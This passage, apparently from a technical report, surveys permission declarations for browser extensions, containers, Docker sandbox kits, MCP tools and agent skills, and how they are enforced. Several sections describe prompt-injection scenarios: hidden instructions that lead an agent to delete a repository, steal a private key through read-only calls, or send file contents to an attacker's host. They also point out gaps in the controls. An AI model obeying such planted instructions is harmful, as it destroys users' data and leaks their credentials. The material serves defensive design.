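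Users must accept the "required" categories to install the extension. An extension can request most "optional" categories later, and the user can switch them off afterward. Technical data is always optional, and the user can turn it off during installation.

The categories leave some gaps. In a comment on Mozilla's *Announcing data collection consent changes for new Firefox extensions* (2025), a developer asked about an extension that contacts an outside service every ten minutes. Each request reveals the user's IP address and that Firefox is open. The reply was that if the request contains no other data, the developer doesn't have to declare even technical data.

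When an update adds a required category to these declarations, Firefox also shows the user the addition and asks for consent again, even if the extension's access hasn't changed. This covers part of what Chrome's rule misses. If Urban VPN had made a comparable change in Firefox and declared it truthfully, users who hadn't already accepted the personal communications category would have seen a prompt. Cyberhaven's attackers would have left the declaration unchanged. Firefox can stop an extension from reading bookmarks without permission, but the data declaration is the developer's own statement, and the installation prompt presents it that way. Mozilla's *Add-on Policies* require extensions to transmit only the data they need to function, but Mozilla can enforce this only after someone finds a violation.

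Mozilla has introduced the system gradually and seems to be behind schedule. It began a trial in a preview version of the browser in May 2025 (*New Extension Data Consent Experience now available in Firefox Nightly*, 2025). Since November 3, 2025, every new extension has had to include a data declaration. Mozilla planned to extend this requirement to all extensions in the first half of 2026 and promised plenty of notice on its add-ons blog. In July 2026, however, its documentation still exempted updates to older extensions until "a later date". At the start of December, the blog's list of recent posts, headed by *Unveiling the All-New Firefox Add-on Developer Hub*, included no announcement of a deadline. Extensions from before November 2025 can apparently still update without a declaration, and these presumably include most of those people have trusted for years.

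Some developers who make the declaration are angry about blunt warnings that caused false alarms about users' data, Cubbins (2026) reports in *Mozilla's new data disclosure policy is backfiring on trusted extension developers*. A dishonest developer can write "none" in the manifest, and Firefox will then tell users that the developer says the extension collects no data. In August 2026 the security company Socket identified 77 malicious extensions in Firefox's store that could pass review and then change after publication, according to Belfiore (2026), in *Firefox : le store devient lui aussi la cible d'extensions malveillantes*. Cluley, in *Malicious Firefox add-ons caught stealing cryptowallet seed phrases and browser credentials*, describes what appears to be the same campaign, in which the extensions stole passwords and the recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets.

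## Container security profiles and restriction by the operator

Phone apps and browser extensions come with a developer's list of permissions for the user to approve. Software on a server usually comes with no such list, and often nobody is at the screen to approve one. Instead the operator sets the limits and the Linux kernel enforces them, so the operator has to find out what the software needs.

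A container is a packaged program that runs with its own restricted view of a machine's files, processes and network. All containers on a machine share the host's kernel (the core of its operating system), whereas a virtual machine has its own.

Programs open files, contact other machines and start other programs through system calls, which are requests to the kernel. A flaw in the kernel code that handles any of these calls can let an attacker escape the container. *BEACON* (Kang, Marin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug in `waitid`, a call that waits for another process to finish, that gave attackers inside a container access to the host.

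### How Linux limits a container

Linux traditionally let its administrator account, root, do anything. It now divides that power into separate "Linux capabilities". Each grants much narrower access than "read files". For example, `CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE` lets a program listen on the low-numbered network ports that web servers use. Docker, whose software made containers popular, gives each container 14 of the 38 Linux capabilities by default, according to Kang and colleagues.

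A seccomp (secure computing) filter limits which system calls a program can make. The kernel runs the filter on every call to check the call's number and arguments. Docker's default filter blocks only 44 calls and leaves more than 300 available. A filter can't allow access to one file and block another, because the call that opens a file passes the memory address of the file's name, and the filter can't read the name stored there.

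AppArmor and SELinux can make that distinction. AppArmor rules name file paths, so a profile can let a database write under `/data` and nowhere else. SELinux labels every file and process and has rules about which labels can access which.

These mechanisms work best together. Most network programs need the `socket` call, but an intruder could use it to open a raw socket and attack neighboring containers. Kang and colleagues point out that an operator can allow the call but remove `CAP_NET_RAW`, the Linux capability that raw sockets require.

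Companies with many containers often use Kubernetes to run them across many machines, in small groups called pods. Its Pod Security Standards define three levels of strictness. "Privileged" has no restrictions. "Baseline" forbids settings known to let a container take over its host, such as mounting the host's folders. "Restricted" also requires an ordinary user account, a seccomp filter and the removal of every Linux capability except, where necessary, the one for low-numbered ports. An administrator can assign a level to part of the system and have Kubernetes reject any pod that violates it. Limiting which outside hosts a pod can contact requires a separate network policy, because none of the levels does this.

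### One allowed call and one refused call

Docker's seccomp profiles are JSON files. This is a cut-down example for Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory and saves copies to disk (a working profile would need dozens more calls):

```json
{
  "defaultAction": "SCMP_ACT_ERRNO",
  "syscalls": [
    {
      "names": ["read", "write", "openat", "close", "accept4", "epoll_wait"],
      "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW"
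    }
  ]
}
```

The kernel allows the six calls on the list. For any other call it applies the default action, which is to return an error.

Suppose a client sends Redis a value to store. Redis makes a `read` call to get the message from the network connection. The kernel runs the filter, which allows `read`, and carries out the call. Later Redis saves its data and makes an `fsync` call to have the kernel finish writing it to the physical disk. The list doesn't include `fsync`, so the kernel returns "Operation not permitted" without carrying out the call. Kang and colleagues describe this failure in Redis containers whose profiles lack the calls for saving to disk. The client never sees a permission prompt, and nobody could answer one in time.

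### Who writes the profile

Of the five sets, D is often missing here. The profile is a statement of G, written by either the operator or the maker of the container software. A few programs, such as OpenSSH, set up their own seccomp filters. But many developers don't, and it is then difficult for anyone else to work out the right list of system calls (Zhan, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation*).

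This arrangement avoids many of the problems with user consent. An operator can make one decision for a whole fleet of servers and test it before anyone depends on it. The incentives favor loose profiles, though, because blocking a system call the software needs can break it immediately, while allowing an unnecessary one does no visible harm until somebody exploits it. The survey *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026) cites a tool, SysCap, that generated lists of Linux capabilities for 193 Docker images. The lists averaged 5.3 capabilities, compared with the 14 that Docker grants by default.

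### Profiles from observed runs

The simplest way to find out what a program needs is to run it and record what it does. In *Playing in the Sandbox* (2025), a study of how developers use seccomp, most participants ran the program under strace, a tool that prints each system call. They allowed more calls in the filter and tried again until the program worked. Some allowed every call strace printed. Two of them allowed the call that starts another program, although their program needed it only during setup. An intruder who took over the program later could use that call to open a shell.

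A recorded profile can include too much, but its more serious fault is that it omits anything the program didn't do during the recording. BEACON, a tool built by Kang and colleagues, tries to reduce this problem by repeatedly starting the same container image with different launch options and simulated workloads, and recording the system calls and Linux capabilities that the program uses. For the top 15 images, varying the launch options revealed 11% more system calls, and varying the workload revealed 22% more.

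The extra calls came from ordinary use. Redis made several only when clients were writing data, and others when they wrote in bulk. Docker's `--init` option, which adds a small helper process, needs two calls, and the container won't start without them. Someone who recorded a profile on a quiet test machine might not discover the missing calls until the container was under heavier use.

BEACON can't try every combination, and even testing ten environments for five minutes each takes 50 minutes. It also can't determine whether to allow a call that turns up only occasionally. Allowing the call gives intruders another target, but blocking it may cause a failure under rare conditions. BEACON relies on the cloud provider and its customer to score these two risks.

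Recording works for other kinds of profile too. *Lic-Sec* (2020) describes a generator that turns logged events into AppArmor rules, including rules about Linux capabilities and network use.

### Profiles from code analysis

The alternative is to work out from the code which system calls a program could make, much as Stowaway did for Android apps. Most programs make system calls through shared libraries, so the analysis follows every path from the program into those libraries and lists the system calls it finds.

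Confine is a tool that restricts the system calls a container can make. *From Hypervisor to Container* reports that in tests on 150 Docker images, Confine disabled 145 or more system calls, which neutralized 51 known kernel vulnerabilities. Confine disabled more than three times as many calls as Docker's default filter blocks, and it did not require anyone to simulate a realistic workload.

Lists from code analysis still include calls the program will never make. Code often chooses which function to run next at runtime, for instance by looking up a handler for an incoming message. Zhan and colleagues explain that an analysis can't determine this choice precisely, so it has to include extra candidates, some of which never run. Better tools can shorten the list, but *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers* (2017) points out that no tool can get it right for every program. That would require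 solving the halting problem, which is provably impossible.

Code analysis can also miss calls because it has trouble with libraries that a program loads while running and with interpreted languages such as Python. The compiled program in a Python container is the interpreter, and its behavior depends on the script it runs. Kang and colleagues excluded such general-purpose images from their study because they assumed it wasn't feasible to reduce the images' access. An agent that writes and runs its own scripts poses much the same problem.

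Combining code analysis with recorded runs helps. Prof-gen, which uses both, produced profiles 20.2% more compact than Confine's and blocked 36.4% more of the calls linked to known vulnerabilities. Zhan and colleagues start with the long list from code analysis, then have the kernel check doubtful calls as they happen. The kernel should refuse a call that didn't arrive by a path the analysis had found. In Kang and colleagues' tests against 45 known vulnerabilities, BEACON protected 87% of containers on average, compared with 60% for tools that only analyze code.

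Like Stowaway, these methods do not measure N. If an operator uses Redis only as a temporary cache, Redis does not need to save to disk, but a recording of the default setup or an analysis of the code would still include that capability.

### What a container image leaves out

An agent's operator needs to know which hosts, credentials and files the agent can access, and even a perfect list of system calls would omit most of this. For example, a program uses the same `connect` call to reach GitHub and an attacker's server, and a seccomp filter can't read the address.

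Container images follow a standard format from the Open Container Initiative (OCI), which has no field for what a container may access. AAIF's *Docker Sandbox Kit Spec*, an article from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body to which Docker belongs, explains that the image records only the software and how to launch it. Access is set elsewhere, such as in the options of a `docker run` command or in a Kubernetes network policy. An operator who pins an image by its digest, a fingerprint of the contents, can therefore be certain of running the same software next month, but not that it will have the same access.

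The gap did little harm while containers mostly ran web services that behaved the same way every time. An agent chooses what to install and which services to call as it works, so people tend to open up access piece by piece. In *Docker Sandbox Kit Spec*, Docker's announcement of the new format, Dupuis admits to granting tokens more access than the task needed and to opening firewall rules because narrowing them took longer. No file recorded these grants, so Dupuis could not have reproduced them for a colleague.

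Android apps and browser extensions don't have this gap because the manifest is part of the package.

### How a sandbox kit requests access

Docker published version 3 of its Sandbox Kit Specification on September 24, 2026, under an open-source license. A kit is an ordinary OCI image that contains its own manifest. Docker's earlier formats kept the permissions a kit requests in a separate file. Version 3 puts them in an annotation, a text field that existing registries and scanners can handle, so anyone who pins the image also pins the requested permissions. A "workload" kit supplies the agent and its files, and "mixin" kits add tools to the workload.

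Docker runs kits in sandboxes, which are small virtual machines. Each has its own kernel, so an agent can have root access inside the sandbox without sharing a kernel with the host. System-call profiles matter less here, and the manifest can concentrate on what the agent reaches outside. Each entry is a request with a type and a version number, for something such as a network host, a credential, a storage volume or a port. The following is shortened from Docker's kit for GitHub's command-line tool, which Bisi (2026), in *Docker Sandbox Kits*, reproduces:

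```yaml
capabilities:
  - type: com.docker.sandbox/network-policy@2
    config:
      runtime:
        allow:
          - hosts: [api.github.com]
            methods: [GET, POST, PATCH, DELETE]
        deny:
          - hosts: [api.github.com]
            paths: ["/repos/**"]
            methods: [DELETE]
  - type: com.docker.sandbox/credential@1
    config:
      service: github
      apiKey:
        proxyManaged: true
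        name: GH_TOKEN
        inject:
          - domain: api.github.com
            header: Authorization
```

The kit can only make requests, which the host approves or refuses. The launch stops if the host can't meet a request that the author marked as required. When a user combines several kits, the runtime (the software that launches them) also checks that they are compatible. It stops if two of them supply the same component, so one kit can't silently replace part of another.

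Deny rules override allow rules. When the agent opens a pull request, the tool sends a POST request to an address under `/repos/`. Only the allow rule covers this request, so the sandbox permits it. If hidden instructions lead the agent to try to delete the repository, the tool sends a DELETE request under the same path. Both rules cover this request, so the sandbox blocks it. The protection is incomplete because the kit allows PATCH requests, which can overwrite a branch's history through GitHub's API.

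The real GitHub token stays outside the sandbox. The agent finds only a placeholder in `GH_TOKEN`, and a proxy on the host inserts the token into requests to api.github.com. These requests are encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt them to check the path or add the token. It can do this because each sandbox trusts the proxy's certificate, as Docker's *Build an agent workload* explains. According to Docker's *Build a tool mixin*, a kit requests access to a credential and access to its host separately, so a kit that requests only the token can't contact GitHub. A hijacked agent can't copy the token and send it to someone else, but it can still use it for anything the network rules permit.

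Unlike a seccomp profile, a kit involves asking the user for approval. In Docker's tutorials, the user stores a key on the host and, at launch, approves the kit's request to use it. After that, agents run without approval prompts by default because Docker treats the sandbox as the safety boundary. The kit's network rules combine with the user's own, and Docker lets an organization set policies that individual users can't override.

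This division of labor seems sensible, because the kit's author knows which services the agent calls, while the user knows which project it should work on and chooses that folder at launch. Neither person could have written the whole list alone for the agent that documents a repository.

The specification also includes two conformance test suites, one for kits and one for runtimes. The runtime tests are important because software can accept a rule without applying it. Docker's documentation of the version 2 format, for example, marks rules for port ranges and blocks of addresses as "Parsed; enforcement pending". A runtime that doesn't support kits ignores the annotation, so the manifest limits nothing. The tests don't appear to cover whether an agent needs what its kit requests, so a kit that requests too much could presumably pass.

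### An update that drops a deny rule

The specification reduces each kit to a list of everything the host must grant. A runtime that controls updates compares a new version's list with the approved one, as AAIF describes. The runtime can apply the update without asking if the new list stays within the approved one; otherwise, it must stop for approval.

Suppose an operator has approved version 1.0 of the GitHub kit above, and version 1.1 removes the `deny` block. The allow rules are identical, so a check for new allow rules would find nothing. But the agent's access has grown:

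| Request to api.github.com | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Read an issue (GET) | Allowed | Allowed |
| Open a pull request (POST) | Allowed | Allowed |
| Delete a repository (DELETE) | Blocked | Allowed |

A kit requests the access covered by its allow rules, minus whatever its deny rules cover. Removing a deny rule can therefore add access, just as adding an allow rule can. Here, removing the deny rule adds every DELETE request under `/repos/`, so the runtime has to stop and prompt for approval. If version 1.1 had kept the deny rule and dropped PATCH from the allowed methods, it would have requested less access than version 1.0, and the runtime could have applied it without a prompt.

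This is stricter than Chrome's rule for extensions, which compares only warning messages. But it wouldn't catch an update like Cyberhaven's, which changed the code and requested no new access. It also protects only people whose runtime checks updates. An existing Docker sandbox keeps the kits it started with, so a changed kit normally affects only new sandboxes.

### Adoption and the move to a neutral owner

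Docker Sandboxes was the first conforming runtime, and neither AAIF nor Bisi names another. Docker's *Kits* still labels the feature "Early Access", but it recommends version 3, and the built-in names `claude` and `codex` now select version 3 kits. Docker says the built-in workload for its own agent still uses version 2, and users can't mix the two versions in one sandbox.

Docker says it worked with AWS, Datadog, Palo Alto Networks, Snyk and several others on kits for their tools. In October, Docker (2026) published a guide to packaging the coding agent Mistral Vibe. Some outside developers have also adopted the format. In *Docker sbx mixin kits v3 and how they work with Business Central*, Fenster (2026) converted two existing kits to version 3 and added three new ones. A month later, in *Docker Sandboxes Kits*, Bisi (2026) built one from scratch for Command Code, a coding agent that is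 not in Docker's catalog. These examples give little indication of how many people use kits.

Docker has promised to contribute the specification to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the neutral foundation that hosts Kubernetes. Dupuis argues that a format for deciding what agents may do is worth less if it belongs to a company that sells the runtime. The foundation's chief technology officer, Chris Aniszczyk, welcomed the plan in *Docker Commits to Bringing the Sandbox Kit Spec to the CNCF* (2026). In mid-October, however, Bisi found that the specification was not yet a CNCF project and that its governance file still listed Docker as the maintainer. Docker had apparently not announced a submission by early December, so a competitor that adopts the format today would rely on rules that Docker can change.

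## What current agent formats declare and what they leave unrestricted

Docker's sandbox kits list the hosts and credentials that an agent requests, and the sandbox enforces whatever the user approves. The formats for MCP servers and agent skills declare less and, by themselves, block nothing. An MCP tool can carry four yes-or-no hints about its effects, a registry record gives a server's location and launch instructions, and a skill can list tools that the agent may run without asking first. Even together, these fields don't show which files or hosts the agent can reach.

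### Four hints about an MCP tool

When a client (the application that runs the agent) asks an MCP server for its tools, the server can attach annotations to each one. Model Context Protocol's schema defines a display title and four hints:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Value if the server omits it |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things as well as add them | True |
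| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside parties, as a web search does | True |

The destructive and idempotent hints matter only for tools that aren't read-only. The defaults are deliberately pessimistic, so a client should assume that an unlabeled tool changes things, may destroy them, isn't safe to repeat and interacts with the outside world. The hints have been part of MCP since March 2025. The July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) removed the opening handshake between client and server but didn't change the hints.

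The hints describe a tool's effects but only roughly indicate what it can access. If the file server in the documentation example labels its file-writing tool as destructive, the user can tell that the tool might overwrite something, but not whether it can overwrite one README or every file in the account.

MCP's maintainers reported in March 2026 that clients mostly use tool hints to decide when to ask for confirmation. A client might run a read-only tool immediately, show a warning before running a destructive one, and retry an idempotent one after a failed call. The maintainers also reported that no client at the time let users filter tools by their hints or showed the hints in approval prompts.

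### Whether a client can act on a hint

According to the MCP schema, hints may be wrong, and clients should never decide how to use a tool based on hints from an untrusted server. When MCP's developers debated the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what use a client could make of a flag it can't trust. They settled on calling everything a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

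The pessimistic defaults strengthen this objection. A client can't rely on a reassuring hint from an unknown server, since it may be false. An alarming hint repeats the defaults, so it doesn't change the behavior of a client that already follows them. Hints are therefore useful for safety decisions only when they come from servers the client already has reason to trust.

The maintainers say that in practice most clients trust every installed server equally. Anyone who installs an unknown server has in effect vouched for its hints, probably without having seen them.

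Even accurate hints can cause trouble if a client considers each tool separately. The file server's reading tool and the fetch tool are both correctly marked read-only, since neither changes anything. Suppose the client runs read-only tools without asking the user. The agent loads a documentation page containing hidden instructions to open the user's private key and then request an address on the attacker's site with the key in it. The agent follows them, making three read-only calls in total, and the user never sees a prompt. The open-world hint shows that the fetch tool can reach outside systems, but no hint marks the key as private, so the client can't use the hints to distinguish this theft from ordinary research.

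Most tools may have no hints. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, randomly sampled 400 servers from those in the official registry that run locally and come from npm, a large archive of JavaScript packages. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations. Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. Whether a tool has hints therefore seems to depend on whether its developer used annotations at all, rather than on how risky the tool is.

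In a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, only 41.5% of tools lacked annotations, so studies of well-known servers make annotations look more common than they are. The random sample is also biased, because it excludes remote servers and any that needed a login to start, and these may include more of the carefully maintained ones.

A client that applies the defaults strictly will ask the user before using nearly three in five of these tools, even harmless ones, and people stop reading prompts that appear that often. Treating a missing hint as a sign of safety would reduce these prompts, but it discards the most protective part of the design. The maintainers say only that clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

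### What a registry record leaves out

A user choosing a server might expect to find its tools and hints in the MCP Registry. The registry's format, `server.json`, has fields for a server's name, description, version and location, along with what a client needs to start it or connect to it. This record, for an invented remote service that handles sales reports, follows the pattern of a sample from Model Context Protocol:

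```json
{
  "name": "com.example/sales-reports",
  "description": "Sales reports for small shops",
  "version": "1.4.0",
  "remotes": [{
    "type": "streamable-http",
    "url": "https://sales.example/mcp",
    "headers": [
      { "name": "Sales-API-Key", "isSecret": true, "isRequired": true }
    ]
  }]
}
```

A user can learn from this that the server needs a secret API key, but not what tools the server has or whether they will use the key to read reports or delete them. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 72,606 version records for the 21,643 servers in the registry in August 2026. None contained a tool definition, because the format has no field for one, so the records can't include tool annotations either.

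A client has to request the hints from the server itself, so a local server's code has to run before the client can see them. Phones and browsers, by contrast, read the manifest before the software runs.

Trying to get a list of tools from a server often fails. Of the 400 servers Afsar tried, 53 needed credentials, 150 failed to complete the opening exchange with the client and 2 were unavailable as packages. A user could therefore have obtained a list from fewer than half of them. Afsar tried each server only once, so some of the 150 may work under other conditions. Under Model Context Protocol's moderation policy, the registry removes "completely broken" servers, along with illegal content, malware and spam.

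By August 22, 2026, remote servers made up about half of the registry, and servers that only run locally made up 44%. A remote server runs on somebody else's machine, so it can't open the user's files directly. Its access on the user's behalf depends on the key or login the user supplies, and it also receives whatever the agent sends. According to Model Context Protocol, the registry's check on who controls a server's name doesn't cover the remote address, so the name is weak evidence of who will receive the key.

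Other catalogs supply some of the missing information. Stacklok, a company that distributes MCP servers, puts tool names such as `get_vulnerability` in a part of the record that publishers can use as they like. Google Cloud's *JSON schemas* describes a separate registry to which developers upload tool definitions and agent cards. Google checks that the uploaded files match the published formats, but this check can't detect a false hint.

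### What allowed-tools does to a skill

An agent skill declares even less. Its main file, SKILL.md, starts with a short header, and the header can have only six fields: name, description, license, compatibility, allowed-tools and metadata. Any other top-level field is an error, as Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Agent Skills*, explain. A skill that writes release notes might start like this:

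```yaml
name: release-notes
description: Write release notes from a project's commit history
compatibility: Requires git, jq and access to the internet
allowed-tools: Bash(git:*) Bash(jq:*) Read
```

The Agent Skills specification defines an experimental field that lists tools that are "pre-approved to run", and warns that support for it may vary between agents. The specification's example covers shell commands that start with `git` or `jq` (a program for processing JSON data), as well as the agent's tool for reading files. Willison (2025) quotes the example and describes the whole specification as heavily under-specified.

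Despite its name, the `allowed-tools` field is defined as a list of tools the agent can use without asking the user, not a limit on which tools it can use. Suppose a skill lists `git log` but not `curl`, a program that sends web requests. The agent can run `git log` to read the project's history without asking. If the skill's instructions then tell it to upload the finished notes with `curl`, it can still do so, subject to the user's rules for other commands. If `allowed-tools` worked like an Android manifest, the agent couldn't run `curl` at all. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least one major agent skips prompts for the listed tools and leaves every other tool available.

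Of the five sets, allowed-tools belongs to G rather than D, even though the vendor writes it. The skill's author approves its commands in advance, and the user accepts that approval by copying a folder. R stays the same because the skill runs inside the agent's existing session and gains no new access. Installing the skill only makes it easier for the agent to use some of the session's access unnoticed.

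The compatibility line in the example states a need, "access to the internet", but it is free text, so software can't reliably compare it with the skill's scripts or turn it into a network rule. The header can list tools but has no field for credentials. In the library of 163 scientific skills that Kassis and colleagues maintain, 29 refer to an environment variable that looks like a credential. An MCP registry record can declare a secret key, but it can't declare tools.

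Few skill authors fill in the field for listing tools. Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 listings from two skill marketplaces in July and August 2026. Of the 6,061 with readable headers, 770 (13%) listed any tools, and more than half of those lists omitted something the skill could do. A language model that read each skill's files found signs that half of the skills could run shell commands, 31% could send data over the network and 13% could access credentials. These figures are inferred from the files rather than from watching what agents did. The sample excluded the most popular skills and those that hardly anyone uses, so the percentages don't describe either marketplace as a whole.

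The low uptake makes sense given the incentives. An Android developer who forgets a permission breaks the app, whereas the only consequence of leaving allowed-tools blank in a skill is that some users see more prompts. According to Pandey and colleagues, four proposals in the specification's own repository would add fields for information such as credentials and required permissions, which would at least give honest authors a place to declare what their skills need.

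### Stores that require hints

Hints are optional in MCP, but OpenAI and Anthropic require them for listings in their own directories. According to a developer's forum post, *MCP submission blocked*, OpenAI's submission form scans the developer's server and requires every tool to set the read-only, open-world and destructive hints to true or false, so developers can't rely on the defaults.

The developer also has to justify each hint's value, but the justification doesn't override the hint. In OpenAI's example, the server marks a tool as not read-only, but the developer describes it as "functionally read-only". OpenAI goes by the server's value until the developer changes it and rescans. This is a good rule because clients will see the hint and not the justification.

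OpenAI also appears to compare hints with tool behavior in at least some cases. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer quotes a rejection notice in which OpenAI objected that one or more annotations did not appear to match what the tool does. OpenAI says incorrect or missing labels are a common cause of rejection.

However, the open-world hint can mean different things on different platforms. OpenAI tells developers to set it for any tool that interacts with external systems or accounts. MCP's maintainers point out that "external" might mean outside the company's network or beyond the local machine. A tool that searches a company's internal wiki could therefore be closed-world to the company that runs it and open-world under OpenAI's rules.

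Anthropic requires every tool in its directory to have a title and either the read-only or the destructive hint, whichever applies. Missing annotations are the most common reason for rejection, accounting for 30% of rejections, according to Anthropic's *What is MCP?*. If a tool lets the caller compose a request to an outside service, its description must also name or link to the API it calls. This comes close to declaring a host, but in text for people and models to read rather than in a field that a firewall could use.

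The labels also affect how Claude behaves, since tools labeled read-only can run without confirmation for each call. This gives developers an incentive to mislabel their tools. A connector (Anthropic's term for a server in its directory) that falsely declares its tools read-only keeps the same access and interrupts the user less, whereas an Android app that declares less access gets less. The quality of Anthropic's review therefore matters a lot, but Anthropic warns that verification of a connector "isn't a security audit".

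Microsoft's 2025 plan for Windows called for MCP servers to declare the privileges they need as well as describe their tools. The plan suggests that Microsoft thought such declarations were practical, but it doesn't protect anyone until Windows rejects servers that declare nothing or blocks servers from using privileges they didn't declare.

### Proposals for richer declarations

MCP's contributors know that four hints aren't enough, and in March 2026 they had five open proposals for new annotations or similar additions. One, which contributors from GitHub and OpenAI wrote after running MCP in production, would add labels for trust and sensitivity. The maintainers explain that a client could use such a label to treat the rest of a session as suspect once a tool has returned untrusted text, and require approval more often.

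In the private-key example, the client would then have asked the user before the agent contacted the attacker's site. The model would be just as easy to trick, and the defense would still depend on the fetch server being labeled correctly.

None of the five had reached the schema by the July 2026 revision. An interest group that includes members from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division, Cloudflare and Anthropic has taken up the subject. One of its open questions, according to Model Context Protocol, is whether to allow annotations that change from one call to the next. This would help most with general-purpose tools such as a shell, which has to carry the same label whether the agent is listing a folder or erasing it.

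The maintainers also suggest asking whether each proposed annotation is a hint or a contract. An annotation that is useful only if it is true, they argue, belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime, which can enforce it. By this test, a list of the files and hosts that a server may reach shouldn't be an annotation. MCP's annotations are therefore unlikely to develop into a capability manifest, and AgentManifest and SkillGuard provide enforced manifests separately.

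Others have filed proposals with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may file one of these proposals, called Internet-Drafts, and filing one doesn't mean that the IETF supports it. A draft lasts at most six months before it needs replacing. Several drafts from 2026 describe machine-readable files for agents, and the two below have little in common beyond the format.

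van Bussel (2026), in *Agent Capability and Profile Model (ACPM)*, proposes a profile of what an agent, platform, tool or model offers. It covers features, prices, service levels and compliance, so that a buyer's software can compare products. "Capability" here means a product feature, such as a kind of memory, with a support level of native, emulated, partial or none.

One small part of the profile covers access, recording whether the product runs in a process, a container or a virtual machine, and whether its outgoing network access is "none", "allowlist" or "full". The data model has no field for listing the allowed hosts. The draft describes its contents as "claims, not contracts", and a vendor can claim the highest of five trust levels without offering evidence.

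The same draft discusses a plan in MCP's March 2026 roadmap for "Server Cards", which would publish a server's details at a standard web address. Catalogs could then learn what a server offers without connecting to it, which the registry alone does not allow. The cards would not add enforcement.

*The Agent Action Control Manifest* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a file that the service an agent calls would publish. The file lists the service's consequential actions and the proof of authorization that each one requires. In the draft's example, an agent must present a receipt to release a payment, showing that a named person approved the payment within the last 15 minutes. The service checks the receipt against its own records of the amount, currency and recipient, and accepts each receipt only once. The agent therefore can't use an approval for $250,000 to one vendor to pay $300,000 to another.

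The service has to make these checks whatever the file contains, so an outdated or forged file usually leads to a refusal. (A forged file could also trick an agent into sending its receipt to an attacker.) A false read-only hint is more dangerous, because a client may skip a prompt and let the action go ahead. But Schrock's file covers only one service's actions, so it can't show what else the agent can reach. The draft also builds on a receipt format from Schrock's own company.

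### Five kinds of declaration compared

Android and Chrome refuse access that isn't in the manifest, whereas an omission in an MCP tool or a skill leads at most to an extra prompt. This is the biggest practical difference between the older formats and the agent formats.

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server can notify a client that its list of tools has changed, but only if the client has subscribed. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, notes that the protocol has no built-in way for a client to check that a tool is still the one the user approved. The skill format has no approval step for updates either, so the agent or the marketplace must do any checking.

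The table uses Android and Chrome for the first two rows and Docker's ordinary containers, without sandbox kits, for the third.

| Software | Who writes the declaration | Vocabulary | What enforces it | Default if the author declares nothing | What happens on update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile apps | The app's developer | Named permissions, such as camera or contacts | The operating system | No access to protected data | The app must ask the user for any new sensitive permission |
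| Browser extensions | The extension's developer | Named browser functions and website patterns | The browser | No access to protected functions or website data | Chrome disables the extension if the update triggers a new warning |
| Containers | The operator or the maker of the container software | System calls, Linux capabilities and file paths | The Linux kernel | Docker's standard profile, which leaves most system calls available | The old limits stay, and the new version may fail if it needs more |
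| MCP tools | The server's developer | Four yes-or-no hints about effects | Nothing in MCP, though clients may use the hints to decide when to ask | The client should assume the worst, but the tool's access is the same | The server may send a notice, and MCP has no built-in check against the approved version |
| Agent skills | The skill's author | Tool names and command patterns | Nothing, since the list only removes prompts | The agent's usual rules apply to every tool | The new list replaces the old one, and the format has no approval step |

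## Two agent manifests that are enforced, and how they performed

Two research teams have built agent manifests that are enforced, unlike MCP annotations and skill headers. Bühler and colleagues built AgentBound for MCP servers, and *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar system for agent skills. Both follow Android in blocking any access that the manifest doesn't list. Both stopped many of the attacks in their tests but failed when an attack needed only access that the user had already granted.

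### From a general capability to one folder

AgentBound's manifest format is called AgentManifest. To choose its vocabulary, Bühler and colleagues collected 16 uses of agents, ranging from web search to legal drafting, from 11 papers and matched the actions in each with the closest Android permissions. MCP servers mostly run on desktop computers, so the researchers compared the list with macOS's permission system. They dropped permissions for phone hardware such as body sensors and merged near-duplicates such as precise and approximate location. They added permissions for environment variables, process control and the clipboard, because a system that blocks everything by default needs a way to allow them.

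The finished vocabulary has 18 capabilities. This is the manifest for the file server in the repository example, with a simplified description:

```json
{
  "description": "Lets an agent work with files on this computer.",
  "capabilities": [
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.read",
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.write"
  ]
}
```

Neither capability names a folder, because the vendor can't know where a user keeps their code. At run time the agent has to narrow each capability to a particular folder or web address, and the user approves the result in a dialog. Here the user allows reading in the source folder, writing to the README and, for the fetch server, contacting the documentation site. If the agent asks for something with no matching capability in the manifest, such as an environment variable, AgentBound aborts the run. A vendor whose server only contacts one API can put that API's address in the manifest,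 but the user has to approve things that change, such as folders, on every run.

This design lets D stay general while G becomes specific. A broad entry for reading files does little harm if the user then grants only one folder. But the protection depends on the dialog, and a user who gets tired of choosing folders and approves the whole home directory loses most of it. The tests don't show how often that would happen, because a single tester gave consent throughout.

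### How the container enforces the grant

AgentBox, the enforcement part of AgentBound, runs each server in its own Docker container without changing the server's code. The container starts with no access. AgentBox then attaches the approved folders, passes in the approved environment variables and opens the firewall to the approved hosts.

Suppose an attacker poisons a tool's description with instructions to empty every file the model reads and send the contents to malicious.org. The model may well follow them. But the source folder is read-only inside the container, and the firewall has no rule allowing traffic to malicious.org, so both steps fail even if nobody notices the attack.

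The network limit is looser than it appears in the dialog. The user approves a web address, but AgentBox opens the firewall to the host's IP address. Any other website at that IP address therefore becomes reachable too, and AgentBox can't distinguish one page from another, which the proxy for Docker's sandbox kits can do. AgentBox also installs the server's package before it closes the network, so a malicious installation script would presumably have open network access for a short time.

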